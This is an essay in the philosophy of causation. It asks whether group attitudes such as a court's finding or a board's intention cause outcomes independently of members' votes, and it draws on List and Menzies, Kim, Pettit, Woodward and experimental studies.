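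List (2019) notes in *Group Responsibility* that when the margin is larger, a group can take a momentous decision without any member being pivotal. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, nobody is responsible for that decision. He suggests that a subtler criterion is needed, for example that a vote contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for that outcome. In a unanimous court of nine, any five votes are sufficient and each of the five is necessary to that set, so by this standard all nine judges contributed to the payment, although no single vote made a difference to it.

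List also describes a court whose judges have the same pattern of opinions as the three employees in the safety device example. Under the premise-based procedure, the court finds the defendant liable, although every judge disagrees. List uses the case to show that nobody voted for the conclusion. But each premise passes by only two votes to one, so if any judge had changed a yes to a no, the defendant would have won. Each judge therefore made a difference to a verdict that they all thought was wrong.

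### How weak is realization-insensitivity?

Realization-insensitivity requires only that the effect persist in some of the closest worlds where the attitude has a different realizer. This is much weaker than the word "insensitive" suggests, because the effect need not occur under every possible realization of the attitude.

Suppose three of the four dissenters would have joined the majority only if the court had ordered the builder to repair the wall and pay nothing. Only one of the four ways to get a six-to-three finding of liability then leads to a payment. The finding is still a difference-making cause, since the builder pays in all the worlds with the actual votes and pays nothing in the closest worlds without the finding. The exact voting profile is still not a difference-making cause, because the builder would also pay in the one remaining six-to-three case. So the relation between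 finding and payment is realization-insensitive, even though three of the four nearest alternative realizers of the finding would not have led to a payment.

This can happen only because the innermost sphere is so narrow. If it also contained the worlds that are one vote away, the first condition would require that the builder pay in every one of them in which the court found liability, or the finding would not be a difference-making cause. When the sphere is narrow, a single favourable case is enough for a cause to count as realization-insensitive under the weak definition. The definition does no harm when the sphere is wide, since any cause that meets it then has its effect under all the nearby realizers.

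The definition also allows a relation to be realization-insensitive even if it would fail in distant worlds, such as one where new judges replaced the entire court.

The attitude must, however, have a different realizer in at least one close world. Suppose the court needs unanimity and votes nine to nil. Any change in the votes would then remove the finding, so no close world has a different profile that realizes it. Condition (iii) is then trivially true, and both the finding and the profile are difference-making causes. In a note, List and Menzies suggest that realization-sensitivity might be a reason to identify a higher-level property with its realizer. This identification seems natural for this court, where the finding amounts to nine yes votes under the unanimity rule.

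### Who decides which worlds are close?

The result for the payment of damages is the same whether the innermost sphere is narrow or wide, but for other effects the width matters. Suppose the published report of the five-to-four court's case names only Judges 1 to 5 as the majority. What caused it to name exactly those five?

With the narrow sphere, both the finding and the profile are difference-making causes of the report's listing those five judges as the majority. The report lists them in all the worlds with the actual votes, and it does not list them as the majority in the closest worlds without the finding. It lists six judges in the nearby worlds where a dissenter joins the majority, so condition (iii) holds. If the innermost sphere includes the six-to-three worlds, the finding fails the first condition, because in those worlds the court finds liability but the report lists a different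 majority. Only the exact profile is then a difference-making cause, which is upward exclusion.

The second answer seems better, because the names in the report depend on who voted for liability, and the court's finding of liability is not specific enough to explain them. List and Menzies give a similar example of a pigeon that has learned to peck only at crimson, where crimson causes the peck and red does not. But the better answer in the court case depends on the choice of innermost sphere, which their formal conditions do not determine.

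They defend a wide sphere by appealing to the way people talk about causes. Lewis imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation for a candidate who then got the job. The person who would otherwise have got it moved to a distant city, met a spouse there and had children, and in time one of their descendants died. Without the letter, that descendant would never have lived and so would never have died. Yet it seems wrong to say that the letter caused the death. Woodward's explanation is that the connection is too fragile, since almost any small change, such as leaving a party earlier, would have broken it. A shot at point-blank range is different, because the victim would have died under almost any ordinary variation in the circumstances.

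Woodward adds that disciplines differ in which changes they require a causal relation to survive. Economists, for example, sometimes require a fundamental causal relation to survive changes in what people know. List and Menzies suggest that the special sciences typically require higher-level causal relations to survive changes in physical realization. If so, the conditions for downward exclusion are generally met wherever scientists are willing to speak of a higher-level cause.

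This is a plausible account of how people use the word "cause", but it cannot establish that any particular group attitude is a cause. If we call something a higher-level cause only if it is realization-insensitive, then every higher-level cause will be realization-insensitive by definition, and we still have to ask whether there are any. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) endorses List and Menzies's reply to the exclusion argument and describes its premise as a causal assumption that we often have good reason to believe. For the court, those reasons would come from its rules and from what clerks and builders do when a court rules against someone.

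List and Menzies call the matter empirical. If a system has only upward exclusion, and no higher-level causes that coexist with lower-level ones, non-reductive physicalism is false of it. One case of downward exclusion is enough to vindicate the view "at least minimally", because at least one higher-level property is then a cause in its own right.

List and Menzies also restrict themselves to deterministic causes, which does not fit real courts well, because some builders go bankrupt before they pay. If the innermost sphere includes even one such world, the finding fails the first condition. List and Menzies say their account extends easily to probabilities, though the results about exclusion would become more technical. *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) proposes asking what changes the distribution of outcomes instead of what brings about a single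 event, and requires the dependence to be proportional and stable. In the builder's case, that would mean asking whether the finding raises the probability of payment by roughly the same amount whichever judges are in the majority.

### Three claims about surviving substitution

People who say that a group's attitude is a cause because it survives the replacement of the group's members may be making any of three claims.

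1. *Persistence.* The group keeps the attitude when its realizer changes.
2. *The link to action.* Whenever the group has the attitude, the action follows, whichever realizer it has.
3. *Dependence.* Without the attitude, the action would not occur.

The calculations about three-member groups and evenly split electorates concerned only persistence, so they would be the same if nobody ever acted on the judgments. Realization-insensitivity is a weak version of the link to action that covers only some nearby realizers. Dependence is the second condition for making a difference. In Pettit's sense, a pattern of behaviour is internally robust if it survives changes in what realizes it inside the system. Internal robustness combines persistence with the link to action.

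Any of the three conditions can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the clerk enforces only rulings that Judge 3 has signed. If Judge 3 had retired before the hearing and a like-minded successor had voted the same way, the court would still have found the builder liable, but the builder would not have paid. The finding persists, and payment still depends on it because the clerk collects nothing without a ruling to enforce, but with the successor on the court, the finding does not lead to payment.

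Or suppose a closely divided court rehears the case every year with several new judges, and the builder pays an instalment in each year that the finding stands. The finding may not last long, but the builder keeps paying until it lapses, regardless of who the judges are.

Dependence fails if the builder's insurer has already agreed to pay the full amount whatever the court decides. The finding could then stay the same however many judges were replaced, and the insurer would pay every time, but the finding would make no difference to the payment.

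Half the board had changed between March and December, when the plant closed, but the intention to close it remained and the managers carried it out. This is evidence that the intention persisted and that its link to action did not depend on the original ten directors, but not that the closure depended on the intention. If the landlord was going to end the lease in December anyway, the plant would have shut without any resolution. To find out whether the intention made a difference, we would need to know what happens at similar plants whose boards never vote to close them, or what would have happened at this one if the board had rescinded its decision. Turnover on the board cannot settle this as long as the intention stays in place.

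List and Menzies's theorem requires very little persistence across realizers. Under their two conditions, an attitude makes a difference to an action if, in the closest worlds, the action occurs when the attitude is present and does not occur when it is absent. Downward exclusion then requires only that the attitude keep its effect under at least one of the closest alternative realizers. The five-to-four finding meets this requirement, even though most single changes of vote would undo it. A unanimous finding is much more likely to survive a change of judges, but it is a difference-making cause in the same sense.

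### Who applied the argument to groups?

Yablo wrote about mental causation, Lewis and Woodward about causation in general, and List and Menzies about mental and neural properties, so none of these ideas was originally about groups. List and Spiekermann later brought realization-insensitivity into political science. In *Group Responsibility*, List uses difference-making to explain how a corporation can control what it does. He requires that an agent's own intentional state make the difference to its choice, which rules out flukes such as reflexes and spasms. He thinks a corporation can "plausibly" meet this requirement because its decision-making structure gives the corporation intentional states of its own. He says in a note that this reasoning relies on List and Menzies, and claims only that the philosophical defences of mental causation "arguably" carry over to corporations.

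In his note, List describes the solution in the seventh chapter of List and Pettit's *Group Agency* as "subtly different" from downward exclusion, but he doesn't say how. The book's earlier argument that group agents are autonomous also differs from downward exclusion. Kang (2015) sets out that argument in detail in *Can Groups Be Agents?*. List and Pettit hold that group attitudes and individual ones can "come apart in surprising ways" because the former depend on the latter only setwise. They call the resulting autonomy "epistemological" rather than "ontological". In practice, someone who watched only the members could not work out what the group believed, and so could not predict the group, criticize it or make demands on it.

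That is a claim about what observers can know. Kang objects that if group attitudes were reducible to individual ones, our inability to work them out would not make the group autonomous. It would not make group attitudes causes either. A weather forecaster who cannot follow individual air molecules may need to speak of a cold front, but this need does not show whether the front makes a difference to the rain.

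Kang also connects the book's argument with multiple realization, but this is Kang's own interpretation, and it concerns different opinions among the same panel of experts. It leaves open whether anyone acts on the panel's belief, and whether they would have acted without it.

The book's general position is at least compatible with difference-making. Briggs (2012), in *The Normative Standing of Group Agents*, describes it as the view that groups literally have attitudes, but that good explanations should not posit forces above the attitudes and behaviour of individuals. A difference-making cause need not be such a force. When the judges vote, the clerk issues the order and the builder pays, the court's finding makes a difference to the payment without adding another force.

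## Does surviving substitution show that the group attitude is the cause?

Under List and Menzies's two conditions, the court's finding of liability caused the builder to pay, and the exact profile of votes did not. But one can accept that the finding was a cause and still think that the votes were causes too. Several of their critics take this position about minds and brains, agreeing that higher-level states have effects but seeing no need to deny the same effects to the realizers. Kim's objection goes further and would leave the finding with no effects.

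### Causes that produce their effects

List and Menzies objected that Kim had never explained his claim that causes produce their effects. Kim wrote in 1998 that the exclusion problem did not require a mechanical conception of causation, but in 2002 he acknowledged that his thinking about mental causation involved production. Other philosophers have given more specific accounts of production, which Blanchard and colleagues describe as requiring a continuous process through space and time from cause to effect, perhaps one involving a physically conserved quantity such as energy.

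The process requirement is clear enough, but it fits organisations badly. The company closed its plant partly by letting supply contracts run out, and no process connects an unwritten renewal letter to an empty loading bay. McDonnell, in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, lists absences among the cases that process theories struggle with. The purchasing manager's failure to write the letter is also an absence, so a critic can't use the process requirement to attribute this effect to an employee rather than the company.

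Kim's principle has another problem, which the philosopher Ned Block named causal drainage. *Mental Causation and Exclusion* (Bermúdez and Cahen, 2015) explains that if a realizer always takes priority over what it realizes, all causation drains down to the most basic physical level. Some physicists think there may be no such level, in which case nothing would cause anything.

Weslake argues in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion* that we can reject Kim's exclusion principle without first settling on a theory of causation. We have good evidence that every event with a cause has sufficient physical conditions, and that some of these events also have causes that supervene on those conditions and are distinct from them. Kim could reply that the evidence for these supervening causes shows only regular connections, not production. But he would need a reason to discount that evidence, and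 he can't use the exclusion principle, because the evidence counts against it.

### Programming for an effect

A computer program ensures that certain things happen, while electrical processes in the machine bring them about. Pettit and Frank Jackson used this analogy for higher-level properties in general. On Pettit's (2017) definition in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, a higher-level property *programs for* an effect if its actual realizer gives rise to a realizer of the effect, and any other possible realizer at the same level would have done so too. A difference-maker is a property whose presence programs for the effect and whose absence programs for the effect's absence.

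We can check both definitions on the court of nine judges, which split five to four. We hold the law, the clerk, the builder and majority rule fixed, and vary the votes over all 512 profiles.

| State of the court | Profiles with this state | Of these, profiles that lead to payment | Profiles without it | Of these, profiles that lead to payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least four yes votes | 382 | 256 | 130 | 0 |
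| A finding of liability | 256 | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| A finding of liability, with Judge 1 in the majority | 163 | 163 | 349 | 93 |
| The exact profile | 1 | 1 | 511 | 255 |

"At least four yes votes" does not program for the payment, since 126 of its profiles lead to a ruling for the builder. The other three states all do. If a state programs for an effect, so does any more specific state that guarantees that state, because every realizer of the more specific state also realizes the more general one. States at several levels can therefore program for the same effect without displacing one another, although only the finding is also a difference-maker.

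Pettit's definition of a difference-maker and List and Menzies's two conditions are equivalent if all 512 profiles count as equally close to the actual one, but they can give different results if the set of closest worlds is narrower. In the earlier variation on this case, three of the four dissenters would have joined the majority only if the court had ordered repairs instead of payment. The finding still met List and Menzies's conditions, but it would not program for the payment, because some of its possible realizers would lead to repairs.

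Pettit's definitions also rule out List and Menzies's compatible cases, in which a state and its realizer both make the difference. Under his definitions, a difference-maker is present in exactly the possibilities where the effect occurs, so two difference-makers for one effect must always occur together. But a state with more than one possible realizer can occur without any particular one of them.

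But on Pettit's view, a realizer such as the exact profile keeps a causal role even though it is not a difference-maker. The profile still programs for the payment, and something at the profile's level or below produces the payment. Blanchard and colleagues therefore class Jackson and Pettit as "conciliationists", who hold that a higher-level property and its realizer both cause the effect.

The definition uses "gives rise to" without explaining it. Someone who thinks causation is production could read the phrase as "produces" and accept everything in the table. This makes the program model hard to refute, but it also limits what the model can establish against Kim. Kim could agree that the finding ensured that some set of votes would produce a payment, and still insist that the votes produced it. Pettit's definition does establish that the finding is causally relevant, in the sense that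 a payment was bound to follow from it however the judges had arrived at it.

### One alternative or all of them

List and Menzies present their account as close to James Woodward's interventionism, on which X causes Y if changing X in an ideal experiment would change Y. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out an important difference in *Causal and Explanatory Autonomy*. Woodward requires that at least one way of changing X would change Y, whereas List and Menzies require, in effect, that Y disappear under all the closest ways of removing X.

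The exact profile of votes passes Woodward's test because switching Judge 1's vote changes the profile, and the builder then pays nothing. It passes even though switching Judge 9's vote would have left the payment in place. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri show that whatever actually realizes a higher-level cause is always a cause too. An intervention that stops the payment by removing the finding must also remove whatever would realize the finding, including the actual profile. So there is an intervention on the profile that stops the payment, and the profile is a cause as well. Downward exclusion therefore never happens on this account. In a 2015 footnote quoted by McDonnell, Woodward agrees, writing that he does "not regard proportionality as a necessary condition for causation".

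Weslake supports Woodward's version with the example of a houseplant that dies if it gets no water or too much, but lives if it gets a moderate amount. Its owner gives it none, and it dies. The lack of water clearly killed it. But if every alternative to a cause had to change the outcome, the lack of water would not be a cause, because too much water would also have killed the plant. The cause would have to be the odd condition "no water or too much".

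The best reply for List and Menzies is that Woodward's condition counts too many things as causes. On his test, the finding of liability caused the published report to name exactly Judges 1 to 5 as the majority, because a ruling for the builder would have changed the names. But the finding of liability is a poor explanation of why those five names appear.

Weslake agrees that such claims are uninformative, but thinks they are true. In his view, a listener who hears that crimson caused the pigeon to peck will wrongly infer that other reds would not have, so we say "red" to avoid misleading them. The better explanation tells us more about what would have happened otherwise, applies to more situations, and would have remained correct if circumstances had been slightly different. He also proposes a test in which we tell people either that the target would have been another red if it had not been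 crimson, or that it would not have been red at all. Weslake expects their judgments about the pigeon to be the same either way, whereas on List and Menzies's account crimson is a cause in one version and not in the other. He reports no experiment, so the prediction rests on his own intuition.

Marras and Yli-Vakkuri similarly distinguish what causes an event from what explains it well. "The cause of lung cancer causes lung cancer" may be true, but it explains nothing. They accept that the special sciences have explanations that physics cannot replace, but deny that this gives higher-level properties any causal independence.

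### Too specific to be a cause

If an overly specific state can't be a cause, much of what people ordinarily say about causes is false. McDonnell's examples are that drinking hemlock killed Socrates and that a dog's bark woke a baby. A slammed door would also have woken the baby, and another poison would also have killed Socrates, so a strict believer in proportionality has to say that poison killed Socrates but hemlock did not.

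A group attitude may also be too specific to be the cause. Suppose the builder's contract sends to arbitration any claim that the court rejects, and the arbitrator would have ordered the same payment. The builder would then have paid even without the court's finding, so the finding fails List and Menzies's second condition. The more general state in which some tribunal has ruled against the builder meets both conditions. If other possible votes show that the profile was too specific to be the cause, the possibility of arbitration seems to show that the court's finding was too specific as well.

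List and Menzies can reply that this depends on whether an arbitrator really was waiting, and that in most cases nobody was, so the finding still holds. McDonnell anticipates this reply and points out that the pigeon example doesn't include another red target waiting either. List and Menzies simply assume that one would have appeared. If we may assume that a target in another shade of red would have appeared, it is unclear why we may not make the same assumption about another poison.

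A harder case for them is pre-emption, in which one cause acts before a backup can. In McDonnell's version, Suzy throws the only rock and breaks a window, but Billy would have thrown it if she had not. Suzy's throw broke the window, though the window would have broken without it. The plant closure can have the same structure. Suppose the landlord would have ended the lease in December if and only if the board had not voted for closure. The board voted for closure, the managers wound the plant down, and the landlord did nothing. The closure did not depend on the company's intention, but it would be strange to deny that the intention caused it.

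Lewis dealt with such cases by looking for a causal chain. The closure depended on the supply contracts expiring, because the landlord had given up the idea by November, and the contracts expired because of the board's vote. If causation passes along the chain, the vote caused the closure. McDonnell objects that List and Menzies cannot use this solution, because proportionality does not pass along a chain as causation would. Each link in the chain can be proportional to the next while the vote is still too specific to be proportional to the closure.

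They could instead hold the landlord's inaction fixed. If the board had not voted for closure and the landlord had still done nothing, the plant would have stayed open. But McDonnell then asks why we may not also hold fixed the absence of other red targets, in which case crimson did make a difference to the pigeon's peck. One possible answer is that a different profile of votes is another way for the same board to have the same intention, whereas a landlord's notice is a separate event with its own history. This difference seems real, but List and Menzies's two conditions do not mention it, so they would have to add it.

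McDonnell concludes that proportionality is a virtue of explanations, not a requirement on causes. *Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* presumably has the same problem if it treats its own proportionality requirement as a strict condition.

### Closure

Downward exclusion conflicts with Kim's closure premise because it implies that the neural realizer of an intention is sufficient for a hand movement but does not cause it. Bermúdez and Cahen argue that this leaves Menzies, and anyone else who uses his account, with three unsatisfactory options.

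1. *Accept that closure is false.* Menzies chose this option, writing that "physical effects need not always have physical difference-making causes". Bermúdez and Cahen think it abandons the main reason for being a physicalist.
2. *Weaken closure* so that every physical effect needs only a sufficient physical condition, which need not be a cause. They object that closure is supposed to support the completeness of physics, the claim that we never have to leave physics to explain a physical event. If explanations cite causes, we have to leave physics to explain the hand's movement. If they cite sufficient conditions, then an explanation no longer tells us what would have prevented the movement.
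3. *Make every mental cause realization-sensitive*, so that its realizer is always a cause too. This saves closure, but no mental cause could then have the same effect under a slightly different realizer. The view would lose the multiple realization that motivated it.

The second option looks better than Bermúdez and Cahen allow. Kim worried that giving up closure would let souls interfere with the physical world. A physicalist who knows that physical conditions are sufficient for every movement of the hand has ruled that out, even without knowing which of those conditions the movement would have tracked. Weslake is less willing to accept this option. He notes that the evidence for sufficient physical conditions also looks like evidence for physical causes, and that it is natural to count whatever is causally sufficient for an effect among its causes. On Woodward's test, the realizer is always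 a cause, so there is no conflict to resolve.

The trilemma has less force against group attitudes. List and Spiekermann treat closure as contingent, true of some causal systems and false of others, and there was never a general reason to believe it at the level of individuals. There is also a sufficient cause at that level, if a critic insists on one. That at least five judges voted yes is a fact about individuals, and under majority rule it is sufficient for the payment. It meets both of List and Menzies's conditions, even when the vote is nine to nil and no single vote makes a difference.

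This rescues closure but creates a problem for the claim that the group *rather than* its members was the cause. As long as the voting rule stays the same, the finding is present exactly when at least five judges vote yes. However often judges are replaced, one can occur without the other only if the rule changes.

### Which substitutions count as small

*List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (Jäger 2021) describes a pigeon that pecks only at red things, and scientists who have just two disks, one crimson and one blue. They pick a disk at random and get the crimson one, and the pigeon pecks. If the disk had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon would not have pecked. So crimson meets both of List and Menzies's conditions, as red does. But the pigeon and its training have not changed, so the exact shade is still irrelevant to whether it pecks.

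A court can be in the same situation. Suppose it has two fixed panels of nine judges and draws lots to decide which one sits. The panel that sat was certain to split five to four against the builder, and the other was certain to find for the builder. Without the actual profile, the other panel would have sat and the builder would have paid nothing. The profile is now a difference-making cause, although the clerk still enforces any finding, whoever made it. On List and Menzies's account, whether the judges' votes count as a cause can therefore depend on who else was available to sit, even if that doesn't affect how findings lead to payments.

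Jäger's other complaint is that nothing in the account determines how large the innermost sphere should be. Suppose someone waves for a taxi. If the sphere is very small, both the intention to wave for a taxi and the mere intention to wave are causes of this. If it is a little larger, it includes worlds where the person waves at a friend, and only the more specific intention is a cause. If it is larger still, it includes worlds where the person means to hail a taxi but gets distracted, and neither intention is a cause.

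He uses a short proof to show how far this freedom extends. Suppose a higher-level state and its realizer are both difference-making causes. Add to the innermost sphere one world in which the state has another realizer. If the effect is absent there, the higher-level state fails the first condition, and if it is present, the realizer fails the second. Either way, only one cause remains, so redrawing the sphere can turn any case of two compatible causes into a case of exclusion.

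List and Menzies defended a wide sphere by appealing to how we reason with conditionals, but Jäger doubts that ordinary speakers ever use one. Suppose Anna bets Beth a dollar that if she flicked the switch, the light would come on. She flicks it and the light comes on. Beth can't keep her dollar by pointing out that the cable is brittle and the light might easily have failed.

For a voting body, the question has a partial answer because the possible profiles form a definite list. Anyone who claims that the court's finding was the cause can specify which profiles the claim covers. It might cover all 512, only those that the actual judges might have produced, or those that likely successors would produce. We can then check the claim against that range. But the result depends on the range, so "the court caused the payment and the votes did not" is incomplete until someone specifies the range.

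Jäger also proposes a replacement for List and Menzies's conditions, adapted from Yablo. A cause must be *required*, meaning roughly that the effect would have been absent if some less specific event had occurred without it. It must also be *enough*, meaning that no more specific event is required. The exact profile of votes is not required in either version of the court case, because the builder would still have paid if the court had found the builder liable by some other set of votes. So the profile is not a cause, regardless of who else could have sat on the court. Jäger's exclusion principle, unlike List and Menzies's, has no exceptions.

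However, on this account the court's finding is not enough on its own to cause the payment, which also requires a functioning clerk and a solvent builder. The whole cause is a detailed combination that includes the finding. Jäger does not claim that this account is final, and leaves pre-emption for later work.

Kertész (2019), in *The chances of higher-level causation*, works within List and Menzies's framework and prefers difference-making to production, but argues that downward exclusion is rarer than they claim. According to Kertész, they tacitly treat a realizer like a shade of red, with other shades close by. Many realizers may not be like this, so a state's having several possible realizers is not enough for exclusion. Votes under majority rule are a favourable case for exclusion, since changing one vote gives an obvious close alternative. The nearest alternative to an informal understanding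 among a company's managers is much less clear.

### What people say about causes at two levels

Blanchard and colleagues found little support for Kim's view among laypeople. Their experiments also bear on List and Menzies's view, which rests partly on judgments about pigeons. In the main story, lizards on a fictional planet develop small tears in their arteries, called arteritis, after eating a plant called a yorgi. Some participants read that all yorgis consist of the same kind of molecule. Others read that there are two kinds of yorgi, made of different molecules that damage the arteries in different ways. A lizard then eats a particular yorgi and gets arteritis.

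In the first experiment, 68 participants chose whether this happened because the plant was a yorgi or because of its molecules. Most chose the molecules when there was one kind of molecule, but participants showed no significant preference when there were two. Kim's argument predicts the opposite shift, because multiple realization is supposed to deprive the higher level of its effects.

The second experiment, with 322 participants, added the option of saying that both answers are true, since a forced choice cannot show whether people think so. It also varied the wording of the question. The third experiment, with 218 participants, changed the story so that arteritis also had two forms, one for each kind of molecule. The table gives the answers of participants who read about two kinds of yorgi and agreed that a yorgi is nothing more than its molecules.

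| Experiment and wording | Both are causes | Only being a yorgi | Only the molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, "made the difference" | 54.8% | 22.6% | 22.6% |
| Second, "caused" | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Second, "physically produced" | 77.4% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Third, "made the difference" | 52.2% | 17.4% | 30.4% |
| Third, "caused" | 64.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Third, "physically produced" | 64.7% | 5.9% | 29.4% |

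A majority accepted both causes under every wording, even when the question was about physical production. Multiple realization made downward exclusion more popular, but it remained a minority view. In the second experiment, when the question was about making the difference, the share who chose "only being a yorgi" rose from 2.3% with one kind of molecule to 22.6% with two. When the question was about causing, it rose from zero to 20%.

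The third experiment also included a question about what caused the particular form of damage, tiny holes in the artery walls, which only one of the two molecules produces. Between 64% and 71% of the same group of participants chose the molecules alone. This resembles the judgment that the court's finding does not explain why the report names exactly Judges 1 to 5. People seem to mind a cause that is too general for its effect more than one that is too specific.

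The stories were about plants and rocks, not organisations, and each multiply realized kind had only two realizers, with mechanisms participants could easily follow. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that people may be less willing to count realizers as causes when there are many of them or the mechanism is hard to specify. Both conditions hold for a large company's intention, so ordinary judgments about companies could well lean further towards downward exclusion.

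### A cause, but not the only one

The most defensible conclusion is that the court's finding and the judges' votes both caused the payment. This follows from Woodward's test, is compatible with closure, and does not depend on the size of an innermost sphere. Most participants in these experiments judged similar cases the same way. Helen Beebee is "pretty confident" that some defence of higher-level causes against the problem of multiple realization succeeds, and says she would bet on Woodward's. Someone who holds a production view of causation and accepts Kim's exclusion principle will still reject this conclusion, but can accept Pettit's weaker claim that the finding programmed for the payment.

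On Woodward's test, though, a group attitude is a cause if some way of removing it would have prevented the effect, whether or not the attitude survives substitution. A court that needs unanimity loses its finding as soon as one judge switches sides, but its finding still causes the payment. If a finding would have led to payment under many other combinations of judges, citing the court explains more than listing the votes, because we also learn from it what would have happened with different judges. Concluding that the court was the cause and the judges' votes were not requires List and Menzies's stricter condition and a decision about which other judges to consider.

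## Which changes must a group's attitude survive?

On Woodward's test, a group attitude can be a cause even if it would not survive the replacement of a single member. Pettit wants group attitudes to be robust for a different reason. He thinks a pattern of behaviour that breaks down under small changes is not the behaviour of an agent, and a group that is not an agent has no intentions of its own that could cause anything.

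### A thermostat, a wasp and a robot

*The Reality of Group Agents* (Pettit 2009) uses three technical terms for the robustness that agency requires. Systematic perturbability means, roughly, that a system responds in an orderly way when something disturbs it. Contextual resilience means that it keeps pursuing its goal when the setting changes. Variable realization means that different inner workings could maintain the same pattern.

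A thermostat lacks variable realization because it has one fixed mechanism. In a simple model, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit that turns on the heating. If the strip snaps, nothing else in the device will do this. We can say that the thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, but we learn nothing more from this if we already know about the strip. Thermostats in general have many realizers, since others use mercury or a chip, but this variation between devices doesn't make any one of them more robust. Pettit's standard is stricter than List's, which might admit the thermostat as a trivial agent.

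The Sphex wasp fails in another way. In the usual telling, it drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of its burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. This routine looks like sensible caution when nothing disturbs it, but if an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp will drag it back to the edge and inspect the burrow again, over and over.

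Pettit uses a robot as his example of a simple system that qualifies as an agent. In *How to Tell if a Group is an Agent* (2014), it works in a kitchen. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) describes a similar robot that scans a table top for glasses and bottles lying on their sides and stands them upright. It has to adjust its approach to each object's size, shape, distance and direction. It may make mistakes in bad light or knock a bottle off the table, but an agent needs to be reliable only when circumstances are normal by some independent standard. Pettit does not count a sunflower that turns with the sun as an agent, because it has to cope only with the angle of the sun.

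The 2014 paper sorts these requirements into internal robustness, which concerns changes inside the system, and situational robustness. A pattern of behaviour is situationally robust if it adapts appropriately when outside circumstances change. The plant closure was internally robust to the extent that it went ahead under the new directors. Whether it was also situationally robust depends on what the company would have done if, say, a buyer had offered a good price for the plant in October.

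### Markets, traffic and bathers

Some groups that are not agents still produce patterns that look purposive. In a competitive market, prices tend to settle where supply meets demand and return there after a shock, as if the market were aiming at that level. Pettit argues that this pattern is only as robust as the traders' own desire for gain. If sellers stopped caring what price they got, nothing about the market would make them behave as before.

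Another of his cases is traffic that blocks an ambulance. The blockage would survive adding or removing one driver, but not a change in what all the drivers care about. They are only trying to get somewhere, and if they all cared more about the ambulance than about their own journeys, they would pull over and nothing about the traffic as a whole would restore the blockage.

The bathers who save a swimmer are a harder case, because they do act together. In the 2023 version, people on a beach see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, nobody can do it alone, and they all clearly see that they can form a chain. Pettit accepts that the rescue is a joint action but denies that the bathers are a group agent. Nothing about how the group is organised settles what they would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if they had been hiking and the child had been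 on a crumbling cliff. We could only guess what helpful people would think of in such a situation. The bathers have only a plan for this rescue, whereas a company or a church has what Pettit calls "a plan, as it were, for making plans".

The market, the traffic and the rescue can all survive a complete change of members. If every trader were replaced by someone who also wants to make money, prices would behave as before. Other bathers who were equally helpful would also have saved the child. So when a group's behaviour survives a change of members, this is evidence of internal robustness only if the new members differ from the old ones in attitudes that could have changed the behaviour.

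### The criterion

Pettit's cases suggest the criterion that a group's pattern of behaviour must hold when its members' group-independent attitudes vary, provided that the members stay committed to the group. Group-independent attitudes are what people think and want apart from their roles in the group. The plant's closure meets this criterion if the purchasing manager, who privately thinks it a mistake, lets the supply contracts run out because the company has decided to close the plant.

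A group must keep acting on its attitudes and revising them in an orderly way, but it need not keep any particular attitude. Pettit (2023) writes that a group agent must be able to update its attitudes "robustly over changes in or of its personnel". If a bylaw had made the board reconfirm the closure, the company would have dropped its intention, but it would have been just as much an agent, provided its managers then renewed the contracts.

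Whether a group's attitude must survive a change depends on how the change reaches the attitude. The intention to close the plant must survive directors' private second thoughts, the arrival of managers who dislike the plan, and grumbling in the purchasing office, but it need not survive a vote to rescind it. If managers went on closing the plant after such a vote, the company would be failing as an agent. The calculations for groups that vote again after random replacement of members measured how often a judgment survives the group's own procedure. A low survival rate means that the group changes its mind easily, but it can still act reliably on whatever it currently thinks.

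### Does the proviso make the criterion circular?

If "committed to the group" means "disposed to do whatever keeps the pattern going", the criterion is empty, because the pattern is bound to survive every change except those that would end it. The market would also meet this criterion, since prices settle at the usual level whatever traders think about religion or football, provided they stay committed to making money.

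Pettit can answer that the traders' wish for gain works differently from the purchasing manager's commitment. The traders' wish leads to the same pattern of prices without any decision by the market. The manager is committed to carrying out whatever the company decides. This commitment led the manager to let the contracts lapse after the board voted for closure, and it would have led the same manager to renew them if the board had voted the other way. To predict what the manager will do, we need to know both that the manager is committed and what the company has decided. We can also check the commitment independently, for example by seeing whether the manager follows company decisions about travel expenses. If the commitment is specified in this way, it is a real discovery that the plant shuts under many different combinations of private opinion.

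Many employees are committed to their company only because it pays them, which makes the company look more like a market than Pettit would want. Pettit grants that members may go along with a group unwillingly, or because the alternative is starvation. He requires only that they act intentionally in a weak sense. In this sense, mountaineers who know that a climb is dangerous intentionally risk their health, even if they regret the risk. Similarly, people who work only for the wage count as members if they foresee that following instructions will contribute to what the group does.

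A member's commitment can therefore depend on a group-independent attitude, the wish for money, and enough variation in that attitude would end the commitment. The remaining difference from the market is that people can stay committed to a company for many reasons. One stays for the pay, another out of loyalty and a third for fear of unemployment, and all of them let the contracts run out when the board decides to close. The company's behaviour can survive the loss of any one of these motives if another takes its place. How often that happens is an empirical question. In a company where everyone works only for the money, Pettit's proviso assumes that the change most likely to stop the closure does not occur.

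The definition may also be circular. If members have to be committed to a group agent, that agent must already exist. The weak sense of intention seems to avoid this problem. According to Pettit, members may understand their organisation well or badly, but they must assume that it has fairly reliable procedures and that they are contributing to its activity. A clerk can believe this without any view on whether the organisation is an agent.

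In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) argues that the circle returns when we ask how a group agent comes into existence. Pettit holds that people form one when they respond to the discursive dilemma by making their collective judgments consistent. Townsend asks why inconsistency should bother people who are not yet an agent, and imagines three television viewers. A majority want Olympic diving to replace one of two programmes, but a majority oppose dropping the first and a majority oppose dropping the second. These majorities are as inconsistent as the court's, but it doesn't matter, because the viewers are not trying to do anything together.

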